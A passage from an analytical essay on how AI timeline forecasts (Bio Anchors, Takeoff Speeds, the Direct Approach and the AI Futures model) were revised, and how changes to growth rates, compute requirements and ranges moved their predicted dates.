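These successes show that misses are less common than a list of failures suggests, but selection can't easily explain very large misses. Suppose someone picks the worst of forty independent, well-calibrated forecasts. Each has about a 1 in 18 chance of a miss as large as the one in the Direct Approach's first range for spending growth, so at least one of the forty would miss by that much about 90% of the time. The chance of a miss as large as the superforecasters' on the cost of the largest run is about 1 in 1,000 per forecast, even after allowing for uncertainty in the cost, so one would appear among the forty only about 4% of the time.

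## How the models were revised, and what that did to their dates

Modelers revised their forecasts in five main ways. A new value for an input speeds up or slows down the whole path. A wider range spreads the probability over more years and may leave the median unchanged. A new definition changes which event the date refers to. A modeler can also make one input depend on others, so that AI that helps with research makes algorithmic efficiency grow faster. Finally, a modeler can rebuild the model's structure.

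| Kind of revision | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| New value | Takeoff Speeds model with Epoch AI's growth rates, 2025 | 2040 to 2034 |
| Wider range | Brendan Halstead's forecast from the AI Futures model, August 2026 | chance of an automated coder by January 2030 falls from 70% to 60% |
| New definition | AI Futures model forecasts what is technically feasible, August 2026 | nobody measured it |
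| Input that depends on others | Davidson lets AI speed up AI research, 2023 | 2053 to 2043 |
| New structure | AI Futures model rebuilt, December 2025 | about five years later, two of them from new values |

### What a growth rate does to a date

Davidson's central guess is that AI able to do 1% of tasks needs six orders of magnitude more effective compute before it can do all of them. In the first version of his model, effective compute grew about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.40 orders of magnitude, so the increase would take about 15 years. John Crox, who updated the model in 2025, used Epoch AI's data to put growth at about 12-fold a year, or 1.08 orders of magnitude, which shortens the time to 5.6 years.

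Faster growth also reduces how far every other error shifts the forecast date. If the gap is really seven orders of magnitude rather than six, the extra one adds two and a half years at the slow rate and eleven months at the fast one.

In 2022 Cotra became the first to change her date, moving her median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. That year she also raised her figure for computation per dollar almost tenfold, but this explains only part of the move. Her assumptions for the years after 2025 together imply about 2.5-fold growth a year, and at that rate a tenfold error shifts the date by two and a half years.

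The XPT inputs moved the same model the other way. Hadshar kept Cotra's computation requirement but used the superforecasters' forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress, and got a median of about 2090. The chance that someone could afford the necessary computation by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. The superforecasters expected faster algorithmic progress, but this was outweighed by their slower growth in spending and slower fall in chip prices.

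| Model | Modeler's own inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | 2050, later 2040 | about 2090 | similar to the superforecasters' |
| Direct Approach | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |

For Bio Anchors, Hadshar also gives a range of about 2065 to after 2100. She got the early end by setting every input to its most aggressive value, and the late end by setting every input to its most conservative. If the inputs were independent, so many extremes would rarely occur together, and the range would be too wide. If a single boom drives several of them, as the AI boom may have done in part, the range is closer to right. Spending on the largest training run has already passed the most aggressive value used for it. The 2090 result is a useful measure of how strongly Bio Anchors depends on growth in spending, but it is poor evidence for a late date.

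### The Takeoff Speeds model with new inputs

Crox made two changes to Davidson's model, and because he reported them separately, their effects can be compared.

The first revision was to the growth rates. Epoch AI had measured physical computation growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Davidson's model calculates efficiency from the growth in research effort, with each doubling of effort producing 1.25 doublings of efficiency. Crox kept the 1.25 and raised the growth in effort to 2.4-fold a year, since 2.4 to the power 1.25 is about 3. The revision moved the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

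This is a much smaller gain than simple division suggests. On a logarithmic scale, growth of 12-fold a year is 2.7 times as fast as growth of 2.5-fold, which should have cut the wait by more than half. It didn't, probably because growth in Davidson's model already sped up later, as investors noticed what AI could do and AI began to help with research. The faster start therefore replaced some of the acceleration already in the model.

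Crox's second change lowered the requirement. He estimated that the best systems of late 2024 had used about 10^27 effective FLOP and could do 2.5% of AI research tasks. Working up from there with Davidson's six orders of magnitude, he put the requirement at about 2 × 10^32, down from 10^36. This change alone moved the date from 2040 to 2032, and the two changes together moved it to late 2028.

Nobody had measured the 2.5%, and Crox calls this the more debatable change. The exact percentage matters less than the assumed size of the gap. Starting from 1% gives a requirement of 5 × 10^32, still far below Davidson's. Widening the gap from six orders of magnitude to eight, as Crox does for his conservative case, raises the requirement to about 10^35.

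He based his final figures on three scenarios, calculated partly outside the model to slow the growth of computing after 2025. Full automation arrives by the end of 2026 in the aggressive case, in 2027 or 2028 in the central one and in 2035 in the conservative one. He gives a mean of 2030. By November 2026 the aggressive case was almost certain to fail. The conservative case assumes that each leading company spends at most a few billion dollars a year on hardware for training, well below OpenAI's computing budget for research in 2025.

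Scott Alexander's 2026 account on Astral Codex Ten draws on Crox but gives different numbers.

| Quantity | Astral Codex Ten | Crox | Why they differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth the modelers expected | 3.6-fold a year | 2.5-fold | 2.5 is the model's default setting; 3.6 fits if spending doubles every year |
| Growth observed | 10.7-fold a year | about 12-fold | 10.7 multiplies separate trends in spending, price and training time; 12 starts from measured growth in computation |
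| Takeoff Speeds date, original | 2043 | 2040 | 2043 is the median of many simulations; 2040 comes from a single run with Davidson's best guesses |
| Same model, updated | 2030 | 2034, then 2030 | Crox reached 2030 only after changing the requirement too |

Three of the four differences are harmless, though the growth figures do affect how large the original error looks. Six orders of magnitude take 11 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and just under 6 at 10.7-fold, so on Alexander's numbers the modelers' slow growth rate added five years, about half the delay on Crox's numbers. The fourth difference affects the argument, because Alexander attributes the move to 2030 to Epoch AI's numbers, while in Crox's account those numbers bring the date only to 2034 and a lower requirement accounts for the rest.

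Later models give dates in the same period. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* reports that Davidson's model with current data gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a newer Epoch AI model that sets the requirement the same way Bio Anchors does, gives 2034.

### The AI Futures model, later and then earlier

The AI Futures Project publicly revises its model every few months. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing its scenario. The team kept 2027 because he still thought it was the single most likely year.

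| Version | Main change | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | first model | 2028, intelligence explosion | 2030, superhuman coder |
| December 2025 | AI speeds up research less | around the start of 2030, automated coder | mid-2032, automated coder |
| April 2026 | faster doubling of time horizons | mid-2028, automated coder | mid-2030, automated coder |
| August 2026 | two new ways to set the requirement | November 2027, automated coder | January 2030, automated coder |
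| November 2026 | new estimate of AI's effect on research | 2027, superhuman AI researcher | 2027, superhuman AI researcher |

The event changes from row to row, so the dates aren't strictly comparable. A superhuman coder makes a company as productive as if all its programmers matched its best one and worked 30 times as fast, and there were 30 copies of each. An automated coder only has to replace the existing programmers. A superhuman AI researcher can replace the human researchers as well, so it normally comes after an automated coder.

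#### December 2025

With Lifland's median values, the first model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 and the new one put it in December 2031. The group attributes about two of those five years to giving AI less credit for speeding up research before it can do all the coding. The first model assumed that if AI doubled the speed of research, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever, whereas in the new one ideas get harder to find. The first model also overstated the effect of half-capable AI, partly because of a bug. Another year comes from counting the computing that researchers need for experiments, since faster programmers still have to wait for results. Slower projected growth in computing and staff adds a year, and new parameter values, mostly for time horizons, add the last one.

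About three of the five years therefore came from changes to how the model worked. The group says these improvements changed its views more than new evidence did.

#### April and August 2026

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) went back to changing values. Kokotajlo and Lifland had both assumed that the time horizon doubled every 5.5 months. After METR's new task set and three new models, Kokotajlo cut this to 4 months and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median moved a year and a half earlier.

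Most of that came from the doubling time. Going from that spring's record 80% horizon of 1.5 hours to three working years, or about 6,000 hours, takes twelve doublings. At 5.5 months each, they take 66 months. Cutting the doubling time to four months brings this down to 48 months, and then cutting the requirement to one working year brings it down to 41 or 42. The total reduction of about two years is somewhat more than his actual shift because his model already assumed that later doublings would come faster.

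In August the group added two other ways to set the requirement. One extrapolates leading companies' revenue. The other, which the group prefers, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today, that uplift minus one doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in May 2028.

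The starting value matters a great deal in this version, unlike in the models built on computation. If it is METR's 1.04, which is Kokotajlo's rough lower bound, the excess has to grow from 0.04 to 19. That takes almost nine doublings and delays the date by nearly two years.

Estimates based on time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo a little more confident. The agreement is weak evidence because he chose the values for all three himself. The group concedes that its authors may have picked values that confirmed their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results before choosing.

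The August post from the AI Futures Project also made the dates consistent in how they treat government intervention. Until then, some of the authors had assumed that governments would not slow AI down, while the published method implied an adjustment for a slowdown. All the dates now assume progress as fast as the technology allows, so they are early for someone who expects regulation or a pause.

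#### November 2026

On 5 November METR published its review of Anthropic, and five days later Lifland, Halstead and colleagues responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in earlier years, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. The group converted this to a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI, which matches 2 to the power 0.8. In August even Kokotajlo's distribution, the fastest of the three, had put the chance of a speedup that large by November below 4%, so the new estimate fell outside his 90% range.

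The size of the miss depends on METR's estimate. The low end of its range, treated the same way, gives a speedup of only 1.2. That is within the 1.15 to 1.3 that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had forecast for the year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi. Outsiders can't do much to narrow the range without the evidence that Anthropic withheld. In Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agrees that AI is speeding up the company's research but says "it's hard to say exactly how much."

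The group's main new calculation leaves the August model unchanged and keeps only the simulations that show a 1.7-fold speedup in November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February 2027. Also requiring a 1.2-fold speedup in May 2026 makes the date later, because it implies that the speedup has been growing less steeply than in most of those simulations. Simpler extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

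Discarding simulations is a reasonable way to update a model that is roughly right. Here fewer than one in 25 simulations remained, even with the fastest settings, and those had the most extreme parameter values. If the model missed for some other reason, such as a wrong structure, the remaining simulations match November's figure by accident and are weak evidence about 2027. The group looked for the cause but reached no firm conclusion.

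In the group's grading early in the year, the speedup of AI research lagged furthest behind AI 2027. The new estimate puts it five months ahead of the scenario. Either research sped up sharply in 2026 or one of the two estimates is badly off.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, on the blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He thinks the forecasters should have revised their forecasts months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI were already describing the acceleration. Naam trusts the slower-growing figures from real work at OpenAI and Google over METR's estimate. METR's estimate comes from well-specified tests, so both findings can be true.

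### What went wrong with Bio Anchors

Alexander argues on Astral Codex Ten that Bio Anchors was a sound model with one bad input, algorithmic progress. He says progress came from computation, as Cotra had said, and better algorithms acted as a multiplier on it. He thinks correcting the estimate of algorithmic progress alone would have brought her date very close to current forecasts.

The arithmetic supports him on the growth half of the model. He describes the gap as about twelve orders of magnitude. Closing it takes 22 years at the 3.6-fold annual growth he says Cotra expected, and 12 years at the observed 10.7-fold. If only the algorithmic part is corrected, from 1.3-fold to threefold a year, total growth is 8.3-fold a year and closing the gap takes 13 years.

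He is also not very worried about the requirement. He says the very high and very low anchors roughly cancel, and that a model with only the most plausible anchor, a human brain planning over hours to days, would give almost the same date.

His critics answer that estimating the requirement was the hard part and that Cotra had no way to do it. One compares the model to a chain of rough guesses, whose errors partly cancel only if every guess has some connection to the truth. Two extreme guesses that happen to cancel don't make the middle one more trustworthy. In the evolution anchor, tiny worms called nematodes account for more than 90% of the computation. The critic doesn't see why the number of worms should bear on how much computation a developer needs, and thinks that a method capable of producing such a figure casts doubt on the other anchors too.

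Kokotajlo thinks the requirement matters more than all the other inputs. He kept Cotra's way of calculating a date but replaced the biological anchors with his own estimates.

In Crox's update, the new growth rates alone moved the date by about six years, and the new requirement alone moved it by eight. With the superforecasters' inputs, Bio Anchors gave 2090 and the Direct Approach gave 2065. The same people supplied both sets of inputs, so most of the 25-year gap must come from differences between the models, chiefly the requirement. On this evidence, Alexander gives the requirement too little weight.

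Kokotajlo's claim fits the remaining uncertainty better than it fits his own revisions. In April 2026, his new doubling time moved his forecast date three times as far as his new requirement did. But a few months earlier, he had asked whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough for an automated coder or whether it would need a horizon of 100 years. Those horizons are about ten doublings apart, which would take more than three years even at four months per doubling.

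An error in growth can also be measured within a few years, whereas nobody can measure an error in the requirement until transformative AI exists, so people will tend to blame growth. Alexander may be right that algorithmic progress was Cotra's largest error so far, but only the lowest values of the requirement could have been shown wrong by now.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had raised a different objection, that a new method would make the calculation irrelevant. If current methods would take until the 2050s, he reasoned, researchers would look for better ones and probably find them before then, so the date had to be earlier either way. Alexander grants that this reasoning was basically right, although he thinks current methods worked sooner than forecast. Some of his critics count reasoning models as the new method, but he considers them too small a change to explain a twenty-year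 error.

### Moved or widened

A forecaster who misses an input's value by a wide margin has reason to change the central estimate and also to widen the range, because the miss is evidence that they forecast less accurately than they assumed. Most of the revisions changed only the central estimate.

Epoch AI's revised range for its spending input doesn't overlap the first Direct Approach range, but it is about as wide. Expressed as yearly multiples, the top of the first range is 1.43 times its bottom, and the top of the replacement is 1.41 times its bottom. The range for algorithmic progress widened from 0.40 orders of magnitude a year in the first version to 0.53 in the latest, far less than the disagreement between methods would justify.

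Cotra's 2022 update gave a new median and a new price of computation, but no new range for the price. Crox assigns no probabilities to his three scenarios. Even the conservative one, 2035, is five years earlier than the date he started from, so his range excludes the answer the same model had given two years before.

The AI Futures forecasts became narrower. Lifland's 80% range for an automated coder ran from mid-2027 to 2085 in December 2025, and from June 2027 to October 2070 in August 2026. Kokotajlo's August range ran from January 2027 to April 2030. Halstead thought the model's output was too confident and widened it to a range from January 2027 to 2050.

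When asked, the AI Futures Project said that another year of data should, on average, reduce the model's uncertainty. It added that uncertainty can still grow if the dates move later, because the probability then spreads over years in which computing and staff are growing more slowly. In August the group wrote that it felt somewhat more confident. Less than three months later, a result occurred that had a 4% chance under its fastest forecast.

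In August, Lifland gave only a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027, but in November his median for the superhuman AI researcher, which is harder to build, was 2027. Lifland and colleagues now also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Each of them gives a single probability, so the range shows how much they differ, not how uncertain any of them is about the model.
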